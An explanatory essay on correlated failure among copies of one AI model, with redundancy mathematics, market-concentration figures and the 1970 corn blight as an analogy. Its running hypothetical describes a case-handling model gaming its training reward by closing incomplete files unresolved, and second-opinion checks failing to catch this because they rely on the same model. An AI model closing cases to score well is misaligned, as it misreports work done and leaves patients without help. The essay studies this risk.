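# Correlated failure when many copies of one AI model share a flawed objective

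## What it means for copies of a model to fail together

Correlated failure is the tendency of several systems to fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. It matters for AI because many institutions now run copies of the same few models. Copies here are separately running instances of a model with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

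Suppose a developer trains a model to handle case files, and hospitals, insurers and government agencies across a country all adopt it. The developer wanted cases resolved, but training rewarded the model for every case it closed. For most files, closing the case means resolving it, but a file with a missing document can be closed without being resolved. A good clerk would write to the patient and wait three weeks for an answer. The model marks the file "insufficient information" and closes it, because training never rewarded waiting.

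Suppose a patient disputes a hospital bill, and copies of the same model handle complaints at the hospital, the insurer and the agency that hears complaints about insurers. Each copy closes the case because the same discharge letter is missing. All three institutions have someone who usually gives a second opinion, such as a senior reviewer, an appeals desk or an auditor. When those were people with different habits, one of them might well have phoned to ask about the letter. If they now consult the same model, they will mostly find nothing wrong with the closure. Engineers use the word redundancy for having several components that can do or check the same job, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. The institutions may no longer have that protection, even though they still pay for the extra checks.

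### How a model comes by its objective

A large language model gets its objective from three sources. Developers first train it to predict a vast body of text, and it absorbs habits from that text along with knowledge. If the text includes thousands of files that overworked clerks closed early, closing files early is one of those habits. Developers then train the model further with a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely than others. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Finally, a developer or customer places written instructions ahead of each task, such as "keep the backlog under 200 cases". Both stages of training change the model's weights, but the instructions stay outside the weights, so somebody can rewrite them in an afternoon.

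A flawed objective is a goal, reward or instruction that people give an AI system and that doesn't match what they wanted. The term does not imply malice, or that the model has desires. The flaw often comes from measurement, because training needs a score that a computer can calculate millions of times. For example, a computer can look up whether a patient's case is marked "closed" in a database, but checking whether the problem was resolved means calling the patient a month later.

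The flaw could also arise less obviously, if every file in the training set happened to be complete. Every case closed in training would then also be resolved, so the scores could not distinguish a model that resolves cases from one that merely closes them. Tests before release would not reveal the difference either if the testers drew their cases from the same set. The difference would appear only when incomplete files began to arrive.

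A model's weights are a file, and a copy of that file contains every tendency of the original, including those that nobody has noticed. The ability to make copies is also much of the economic appeal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, points out that developers can spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances. Most systems choose each word partly at random, so copies don't give identical answers, and one will sometimes keep open a case that another closed. They still share the same tendency, and how much protection the variation gives can be calculated.

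A flaw of this kind may do no harm for months. Then the hospitals switch to a new discharge form, and one of its pages fails to upload. In the same week, every copy in the country starts receiving incomplete files. The flaw in the model is a common cause, which is a single fault that makes several components fail. The faulty upload is a shared trigger, which is a condition that many copies encounter in the same period and that activates a flaw they all have.

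### Four things that institutions can share

The term monoculture comes from farming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the definition to include systems that are merely built in similar ways. They also proposed a "component-sharing hypothesis", which predicts that if decision-makers build their systems from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will be failed by every one of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who think the critics overstate the danger, use the strict definition in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, where monoculture means one algorithm for all decisions of a type. They call the opposite polyculture.

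The wider sense suits AI models better. A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar systems, and a polyculture exists when their systems differ in ways that affect their errors. "Similar" can mean at least four different things.

The hospital and the insurer most obviously share the model's weights, since both run the same file. Models with different weights can still share a training objective. If a rival developer builds its own case-handling model and also scores it on closures, because the trade counts closures, that model may well pick up the same flaw. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists other overlaps between models from different developers, including pre-training data, architecture, later training recipes and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a larger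 model's outputs and may pass on the larger model's defects.

Institutions with little else in common can share instructions, as when a consultant sells the same template to an insurer and a hospital that use different models. A developer's default instructions can reach every customer at once. Inputs can mislead systems of any design. For example, a form with a missing page will mislead two unrelated models, and quite possibly a human clerk.

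The remedies differ accordingly. Changing supplier removes the common weights but leaves the form unchanged. The evidence needs sorting in the same way, since most studies and incidents bear on only one of the four. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, includes among other comparisons one between models from different companies. Any correlation between those models can come from common training or common inputs but not from identical weights, so that comparison doesn't measure the effect of using copies of one model.

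### Outages, chain reactions and collusion

Three other kinds of trouble can look like a shared flaw from a distance.

A service outage also hits all of a supplier's customers together, but they notice it at once, and the supplier's engineers start work within minutes. With a flawed objective, the service keeps running and the closure figures look excellent. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar distinction drawn by a working group of the consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and regulators. The group said that trouble after a provider outage could unfold within minutes, while correlated errors may build up gradually and become apparent only when somebody compares firms. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October, members had already listed dependence on a few critical vendors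 separately from the wide use of similar models, which they thought could produce correlated errors "even across different vendors".

Firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers can differ between cloud services and AI models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three outside suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the model providers.

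Errors can also spread between systems when one system's output becomes another's input. Hammond and colleagues call this error propagation and ran a small experiment on it. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many of ten factual questions per article it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Cutting the links in such a chain stops an error from spreading, but it doesn't help when copies share a flawed objective, because each copy already has the flaw.

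Correlated failure also differs from deliberate coordination. Hammond and colleagues use the term collusion for AI systems that cooperate where people do not want them to, such as sellers' agents that keep prices high. The hospital's copy and the insurer's copy exchange no messages, and neither needs any information about the other. An investigator who searched the logs for collusion would find none, even though the patient's three cases were closed.

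### Why institutions end up with the same model

Hammond and colleagues note that few developers have the resources to build the most capable models, which keeps the number of such models small, although they add that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have recently done so more cheaply. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements point to high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects all along the AI supply chain.

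Buyers with the same task have reason to choose the same model, the one that performs best at it. Each buyer can be right to choose it even when all of them end up worse off because they chose alike. Researchers have worked out how this can happen in hiring.

Convenience may matter as much as either. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals' use of predictive AI, which scores patients for risks such as readmission. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had some from the company that supplies their electronic health records, though about half also used models they had built themselves. Among customers of the leading records supplier, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. The records market is concentrated. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* puts Epic Systems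 at 43.7% of acute-care hospitals in 2025. Records software has also begun to include generative AI, the kind that writes text. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI built into their records software in 2024.

An institution that buys its model from a supplier generally gets the supplier's updates too. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members discussed how little control firms may have over these updates, which often come at short notice.

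The fullest recent figures on the concentration of model use come from finance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators around the world. Of the 615 organisations that answered the question about models, 423 (69%) used OpenAI's, 47% used Google's and 32% used Anthropic's. Respondents could name several developers. OpenAI's share was 76% among financial firms and 48% among regulators, so some regulators very probably rely on the same developer as the firms they supervise. The centre's summary of the survey, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds that 63% of firms and 65% of regulators use internal workflows built on outside models. The economists from the Bank for International Settlements write that five providers account for over 80% of the models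 in use, but the counts in the full report look lower, with the five most-named developers receiving a little under 70% of all mentions.

These numbers show which suppliers organisations use, but not which models. "OpenAI" in the survey covers several families of models, including one that transcribes speech. A bank that transcribes calls with one of them and a bank that screens loans with another are not running copies of the same model. So at most 69% of the organisations in the sample could be running any single OpenAI model, and the true share may be far lower. Participation was also voluntary, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions.

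Outside finance, two suppliers appear to lead the market rather than one. VentureBeat (2026) reports card and invoice data from the payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 50,000 US businesses. In April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that 16% of businesses pay both, twice the share of a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different tools, or that companies may be trying out a second vendor before settling on one. In either case, the companies are not using one supplier's model to check the other's work.

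### Homogeneity as a risk

Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the ways networks of AI systems can go wrong. They argue that because few developers can afford to build leading models, many AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) will probably run on a small number of similar models if current trends continue. Each of those models then becomes a critical point in the network, on which an outsized number of other systems depend. The agents built on them will also tend to have the same failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data and training new models on the output of old ones could make this worse.

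They point out that a system's good performance in isolation doesn't show whether other systems with the same training will fail alongside it. To reduce this risk, they suggest diversifying the underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. They base this argument on how developers build and sell models. The two case studies in that part of their report concern errors or attacks that spread from system to system, and neither measures how often copies fail together.

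The claim is that when many institutions run copies of one AI model, a flawed objective in that model will tend to produce the same mistakes in all of them during the same period. The second opinions, rival firms and outside reviewers that normally catch mistakes would then tend to miss them, because they depend on the same model. If the mistakes did harm quickly enough, or went unnoticed for long enough, the damage could become impossible to repair.

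## How correlation removes the protection that redundancy gives

Redundancy works because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two reviewers working independently each miss one faulty file in ten, both will miss the same faulty file one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the risk for ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

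Most real groups of checks fall between these extremes, but a small amount of dependence is enough to remove nearly all of the protection.

### Ten checks with a common cause

Nuclear engineers met this problem early, because a reactor may have several pumps for the same job and a single design error can disable them all. In the 1970s Karl Fleming, a nuclear safety engineer, proposed the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those that happen independently and those with a common cause that disables the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

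Suppose β is 0.1 for the ten checks. Each check misses 10% of faults, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, so about 1% of all faults get past every check. The remaining misses are independent and almost never coincide in all ten, so they add almost nothing to that 1%. This is a hundred million times the rate for independent checks.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 0.1 |
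|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% |

The second check is still well worth having. After the third, an institution gains almost nothing by adding more checks of the same kind, but halving β would halve the rate at which faults get through.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same model to AI systems that review other AI systems. Engineers following IEC 61508 would expect a β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. For AI models from seven vendors, the paper derives a β of about 0.46, though this is the highest value consistent with its data. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that when a voting rule combines the agents' answers, the system can't fail less often than the rule itself does, however many agents vote.

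The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common-cause event disables every component. Engineers also use versions in which such an event disables each component with some probability. Those versions suit language models better, since one copy may avoid an error that another makes.

### The same average with a different spread

Correlation doesn't make any single institution more likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 3 of that, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. If they are fully correlated, there is a 99% chance that none of the institutions fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

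If each failure costs £1 million and the costs simply add up, the expected bill is £10 million whether failures are independent or fully correlated. Correlation increases expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, if twice as many failures do four times the harm, expected harm is about 90 times greater with full correlation than with independence.

Correlation also matters when recovery depends on some institutions still working. A hospital that finds it has wrongly closed thousands of files can borrow clerks from a neighbouring hospital or send patients there, but not if the neighbour has just found the same problem.

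Correlation can help in other arrangements, such as those in which every part must work. Suppose an application must pass through ten offices in turn, each of which has a 10% chance of failing to process it. If the offices fail independently, the application gets through 35% of the time. If they all fail together or not at all, it gets through 90% of the time. Correlation is harmful when one working part would be enough, which is the situation redundancy is meant to create.

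### What averaging can't remove

Institutions also use redundancy by averaging several estimates, as when a bank combines forecasts of house prices. Suppose each of N forecasts has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two forecasts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

To find the variance of the average error, add up the N individual variances and the covariances of the N(N−1) ordered pairs, then divide by N²:

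Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term of the result shrinks towards zero, but the second, ρσ², stays the same because it doesn't contain N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses the same formula and calls the second term a floor, because adding more AI agents can't push the variance below it.

The effective number is the number of independent forecasts whose average would have the same variance. The average of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n, and setting that equal to the expression above gives:

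Effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation (ρ) of about 0.68 between copies of the same model answering factual questions. At that value, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

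This formula measures only scatter, so it leaves out any error that is the same in every case. If every copy undervalues every house by 5%, this error adds nothing to σ² or ρ, and averaging the copies' estimates doesn't reduce it.

The effective number can also be a misleading guide to how often all the checks fail together. In the example with a β of 0.1, the correlation between any two checks' misses is only about 0.09, and the formula makes the ten checks worth 5.5 independent ones. That many independent checks would all miss a fault about three times in a million, but the ten checks all miss one time in a hundred, as often as two independent checks would.

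### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

The obvious way to lower β is to have different people build each system. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make flight control and other programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where redundancy had a good record. As Eckhardt and Lee (1985) point out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, hardware designers assumed that their components shared no design faults and failed mainly by wearing out, at different times. Software doesn't wear out, so when a program fails, the fault was usually there from the start.

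Eckhardt and Lee, who worked at NASA, imagined the whole population of programs that competent teams might write to one specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero and a hard one has a higher θ. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both of their programs fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users will supply gives:

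Chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications. So programs can fail together even though they share no code and their programmers never spoke.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, and that each system fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each system then fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, two systems would fail together 0.25% of the time. But both fail on one in four hard inputs, so they actually fail together 2.5% of the time, which is ten times as often. For three systems, the joint failure rate is a hundred times what it would be under independence.

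Redundancy still helped in most of the cases Eckhardt and Lee worked through. In one case, nearly 99% of inputs caused no failures, and only 10% of programs failed on even the hardest inputs. Five versions deciding by majority vote cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted an improvement of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would have taken 17 versions instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distributions behind these numbers, since nobody then had good data on how the probability of failure varies from input to input.

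Voting can also make things worse, because when more than half of the population of versions fails on an input, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

The same reasoning shows how much protection randomness gives when the copies come from one AI model. Let θ(x) be the chance that a copy fails on input x. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, θ would be either 0 or 1, and a second copy would catch none of the first copy's errors. Suppose instead that each copy independently has a 90% chance of wrongly closing a file with a missing page, and that copies at three institutions handle the same patient's file. All three close it 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that at least one keeps it open. This is useful protection if one open file is enough to get somebody to look for the page. If the majority decides, the file is wrongly closed 97%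 of the time, compared with 90% for a single copy.

Versions fail together less often when different inputs are hard for each of them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, allows each version to come from a different development method and finds that this lowers the chance of several versions failing at once. In the formula, the covariance between the two methods' θ values replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

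Software written by language models shows a pattern much like the one Eckhardt and Lee described. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by the same model fail in more similar ways on difficult inputs, probably because unusual cases expose a limited set of difficulties.

### Random flaws and triggered flaws

Having many copies can make some flaws easier to find. Suppose a model has a flaw that causes a failure at random once in a million uses. An institution that uses the model 1,000 times a day would see the failure about once every three years, and might well blame a clerk's mistake. If the model is used a billion times a day across all users, the failure happens 1,000 times a day. Somebody will probably notice the pattern, and the developer can then correct every copy. All the copies have the flaw, but their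 failures are scattered over different users and days, so they are only weakly correlated.

Heavy use does not expose a flaw whose trigger never occurs. If a model mishandles files with a missing page, a billion uses without such a file reveal no more about the flaw than ten would. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is three in a billion for a billion trials. The rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones.

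Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed mix. If the mix changes, the failure rate can change even though θ stays the same for every input. Suppose each copy wrongly closes 90% of incomplete files, and a new form raises the share of incomplete files from zero to 20%. The failure rate jumps from zero to 18% with no change to the model.

Many triggers appear in only a few places at first. If incomplete files turn up occasionally at a few hospitals, a model with many users will encounter them sooner than a model with few, and its developer may have time to correct the flaw before such files become common. The dangerous triggers are those that first appear everywhere at once, such as a change in the law, a date or a national form, because the developer has no warning before the copies fail.

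### How a low average hides a high correlation in rare conditions

Suppose that on ordinary days 1,000 institutions each have an independent 1% chance of failing, and that on one day in 10,000 a shared trigger makes them all fail. On any given day, there is then a one in 10,000 chance that none of them is working. The formula for the effective number understates this risk. Over all days, the correlation between any two institutions' failures is only about 0.01, so the formula treats the 1,000 institutions as about 93 independent ones, which would almost never all fail on the same day.

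The same correlation of 0.01 could arise in a much safer way. If every institution's chance of failure drifted up and down a little from day to day, bad days might see 40 or 50 failures and practically no day would see 200. The average correlation doesn't distinguish this case from the one with the trigger. With the trigger, an analyst who collected data for a year would probably not even measure 0.01, because there is a 96% chance that it would not occur in that time.

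Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more systems, the failure rate of each one and the correlation of every pair don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three systems face four equally common kinds of day. On each of the first three, a different system fails alone, and on the fourth all three fail. Each system fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, just as independent systems would. If every outcome is reversed, so that working systems fail and failed ones work, the failure rates and pairwise correlations stay the same, but the three systems never all fail together.

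Chen also tested how misleading pairwise correlations are in practice, using 67 language models from 21 providers and 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction. The figure could still be too high, because a problem with a mistake in its answer key would be counted as one that every model failed. Chen tested different models rather than copies of one.

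*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gives one explanation of how correlation can jump. It divides the variance of each AI trader's errors into a part shared by traders using the same family of models, a part shared by all traders because they face the same conditions, and a part unique to that trader. If these parts are 1, 1 and 8 in normal times, the correlation between two traders' errors, which is the shared fraction of the total variance, is 0.2 for traders using the same family and 0.1 for traders using different ones. If a false report then reaches everyone and raises the part due to common conditions from 1 to 91, the correlations rise to 0.92 and 0.91. Using different model families therefore halves the correlation in normal times but barely reduces it when the false report arrives.

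*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from resilience research that redundancy protects a system only if the components doing the same job respond differently to a disturbance. To find out whether its checks are independent, an institution would therefore have to compare how they respond to the same disturbance, for example by giving them all a batch of files with the same page missing. It can run that test only for disturbances somebody has thought of.

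## Crop monoculture and the 1970 corn blight

In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States. Farmers had bought their seed from many companies and under many names, but most of it shared an inherited component that the fungus attacked. Some plant pathologists had worried about uniform crops for years. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, wrote that the public and most scientists took up this concern only after the epidemic.

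### A way to avoid pulling tassels

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. A seed company plants both lines in one field and has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the mother plants' tassels, which shed the pollen.

A type of corn from Texas let seed companies stop pulling tassels. A gene in its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, left the plants without working pollen. Plants inherit cytoplasm from their mothers, so a company could breed this trait into any mother line. A gene from the father line then restored fertility in the farmer's crop. Other sources of male sterility existed, but Shike reports in *When the Corn Died* that companies preferred the Texas one because it didn't break down in hot weather. Seed companies used it widely from the early 1960s. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90% of US corn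 contained the Texas cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an account from Purdue University.

A farmer could not easily have avoided the blight by buying another brand of seed. Heistad (1984), in *Crop seeds, part 1*, a radio report on the blight, noted that seed was sold under many brand names and variety numbers, but that one company's seed contained much the same genetic material as another's. Figures reproduced in the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) show that hybrids made from six inbred lines covered at least 71% of corn acreage in 1969.

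But using more inbred lines would not have prevented the blight. In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that American hybrids differed genetically, because breeders used many inbred lines, but that almost all had the same cytoplasm. A company that doubled its number of lines would still have exposed every one if it put them all in Texas cytoplasm.

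### Why the trials found nothing

Breeders Everett and Loesch at Cornell University had compared corn with and without the sterile cytoplasm. They measured more than 500 plants per entry and found no significant difference in height or yield. A "very preliminary" check did find the sterile plants more susceptible to two other fungi, but companies had no reason to hesitate based on yield.

The blight fungus was already in the country, where it rarely did much damage. Then a new strain, race T, appeared and produced a toxin deadly to plants with Texas cytoplasm. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* traces both the sterility and the sensitivity to the toxin to a single gene, so breeders had no simple way to remove the weakness without losing the labour saving. The gene's protein sits in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. *3-Hydroxypropanoic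 acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that when certain molecules bind to the protein, it opens pores in the mitochondrial membrane and the cell dies.

The flaw stayed hidden through years of good harvests until race T arrived and triggered it. According to the National Research Council, breeders can't detect that a new variety has become more susceptible to a disease if that disease is rare or absent in their plots.

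### The warnings

Two plant breeders in the Philippines saw the fungus severely damage hybrids with Texas cytoplasm as early as 1957 and published reports in 1962 and 1965, according to *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reposted chapter of a 1985 book that is hostile to the seed industry. Other records support the outline of this account. *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot* (Villareal, 1963), a Philippine master's thesis, examined the link between the cytoplasm and the disease, and *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new strain in the Philippines to 1961.

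According to Doyle, two Americans followed up the reports. In 1963 Hooker and colleagues compared normal and Texas cytoplasm versions of the inbred lines that had failed in the Philippines. They found no difference and did not publish. Their plants and comparison were right, but they had not used race T. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest corn seed company, wrote in 1965 that nobody had noticed a difference in the United States and suggested that the Philippine environment might have weakened the plants.

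The next warning involved a different fungus. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) includes recollections by Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist there who investigated an outbreak of yellow leaf blight in 1968. In the seed producers' fields, the mother plants were badly blighted but the father plants had little damage. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. That autumn Worf told a meeting of seed producers to go back to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, and the industry's main distributor of inbred seed stood up and berated Worf.

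Worf wrote this half a century later, but at least one company seems to have reached a similar conclusion at the time. According to Doyle, Funk Brothers noticed in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and milder blights, and switched back to an older kind. In October 1970 it had resistant seed to sell, at a 17% higher price.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) argues that the seed companies were mainly unlucky. This is persuasive for the years before 1968. Nuclear genes determined resistance to almost every disease then known, so breeders had little reason to worry about a uniform cytoplasm. The argument is less persuasive for the next two years, because a controlled comparison had shown that the cytoplasm could affect resistance. By the time Hooker noticed the new blight in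 Illinois in the autumn of 1969, companies had already harvested the seed for 1970, so it was too late to change much.

### The epidemic

Race T was spreading in Florida by late February 1970. The weather in the South and the eastern Corn Belt was warm and damp, the fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and the wind carried its spores north. By late August the fungus had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Phil Specht, who farmed 900 acres in Iowa, told Heistad that he and a neighbour drove around the township that month and found blight in every field they walked into.

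Estimates of the damage vary. Bauer compares the July forecast of 83.1 bushels an acre with a harvest of 71.7, about 14% lower, though drought caused some of the shortfall. Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop and $1 billion, and Balint-Kurti and Pataky put it at 16%, worth about $8 billion today. Shike gives 25%, well above most estimates. Some southern states lost more than half their corn.

The share of the national crop lost was far smaller than the share that carried the flaw, because the fungus also needed the right weather. Drought limited its spread in the western Corn Belt. The shared cytoplasm made crop failure possible on almost every farm, but which farms lost their crops depended on local conditions.

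Commodity traders panicked and exchanged a record 193 million bushels at the Chicago Board of Trade on one day in August. Most shoppers noticed little because the country had corn in storage and could feed other grains to its livestock. The biologist Garrison Wilkes pointed out that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

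### Two seasons to replace the seed

The remedy was to go back to corn with normal cytoplasm, which was simple because that corn still existed and workers could still pull tassels by hand. Pioneer had one new hybrid that it had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm. Terry Williams, a company scientist, gave a parent in Indiana enough seed to plant 15 acres of it, and farmers drove from all over to see why that field was still healthy.

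Producing enough seed took longer. Companies grew extra crops over the winter in places such as Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but Doyle says that by spring there was new resistant seed for only about 23% of the 1971 crop. Shike's figure is about half, but it includes partially resistant seed. Companies sent much of the resistant seed to the South to create a barrier against the fungus, and sold susceptible seed in northern and western states that had escaped the worst of the blight. Farmers in between often got a blend of the two. Supplies were back to normal in 1972.

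The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier in 1971 than it had in 1970, but losses that year were small, so Balint-Kurti and Pataky describe the epidemic as lasting a single year. Bauer attributes the small losses mainly to cool, dry weather in July and August, and only partly to the new seed. In a wet summer, losses might have been much larger in the first year of replacing the seed.

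### The Academy's report and the problem of counting varieties

The National Academy of Sciences concluded in its 1972 inquiry, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, that technology had made American corn plants "as alike as identical twins", so whatever made one plant susceptible made them all susceptible. It found most other major crops similarly uniform. In 1969, for example, two pea varieties covered 96% of the pea acreage, and nine wheat varieties covered half the wheat acreage. The Academy traced this uniformity to economic and legislative pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop.

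*Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (Duvick, 1984) reports that the committee recommended growing more varieties of each crop, breeding more genetic diversity into them and collecting disappearing strains. But in Duvick's 1981 survey of breeders, only 5% of corn breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, and 64% said it was not serious.

Researchers could not easily establish whether crops had become safer. Duvick argued that diversity had increased since 1969, but another plant scientist, Stephen Smith, replied that more varieties do not necessarily mean more genetic diversity. By 1993 the US Department of Agriculture had stopped recording how much land each variety covered, so nobody could repeat the Academy's calculation.

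Replacing a failed variety can also recreate the problem. Browning describes how oats derived from a variety called Victoria covered 98% of Iowa's oat land in the 1940s before a new blight struck them. Farmers switched to oats derived from another variety, Bond, and these made up 95% of the state's oats in 1948. The switch ended the blight, but a new race of rust fungus soon overcame the Bond oats. Browning thought the corn epidemic might not have happened if breeders had learned from this.

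### Planting varieties together

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known large test of diversity as a remedy, in Yunnan, south-western China. The main disease was rice blast, which is caused by a fungus. Farmers planted rows of the local glutinous (sticky) rice, which is highly susceptible to blast, among a more resistant hybrid. They planted these mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and the researchers kept plots of single varieties for comparison.

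Blast on the susceptible rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures, and that rice yielded 89% more. For the whole field, a summary by PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, reports a gain of 18%, meaning that a farmer would have needed 1.18 acres of separate crops to match one acre of the mixture.

A follow-up study, *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005), found that mixing varieties reduced blast by more than 90% on the glutinous rice but by only 30 to 40% on the resistant hybrid. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes that some of the pairs the researchers tried failed to control the disease.

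Mixtures protect plants partly because a spore from a susceptible plant is more likely to land on a resistant one, where it does little harm. In the rice fields, the glutinous plants were also 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrid, which probably kept them drier and gave them more light.

### Bananas, where no substitute was ready

Corn growers could go back to the older seed. Banana growers have had a harder time because each commercial variety consists of clones, grown from cuttings rather than seed. Until the mid-twentieth century, the export trade depended on a variety called Gros Michel. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, ruined its plantations, and over several decades exporters replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, which resisted the strain then spreading.

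Almost all exported bananas are now Cavendish, and a newer strain of the fungus, tropical race 4, kills them. It spread from Asia to Colombia in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023. No fungicide cures an infected plantation, and the fungus can survive in the soil for decades, so replanting with the same variety fails. In 2024 Australian regulators approved a genetically modified Cavendish that resists the strain, but its developers had no immediate plans to sell it. A replacement must also ripen, ship and taste much like Cavendish, because the trade is built around that variety.

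### What carries over to AI

Buyers did not see the Texas cytoplasm listed in seed catalogues. Similarly, a hospital comparing three AI products may be comparing three brands built on one model, and even different models may share hidden components. Companies adopted the cytoplasm because it saved labour in seed production. It did not increase corn yields, and much of the risk fell on farmers.

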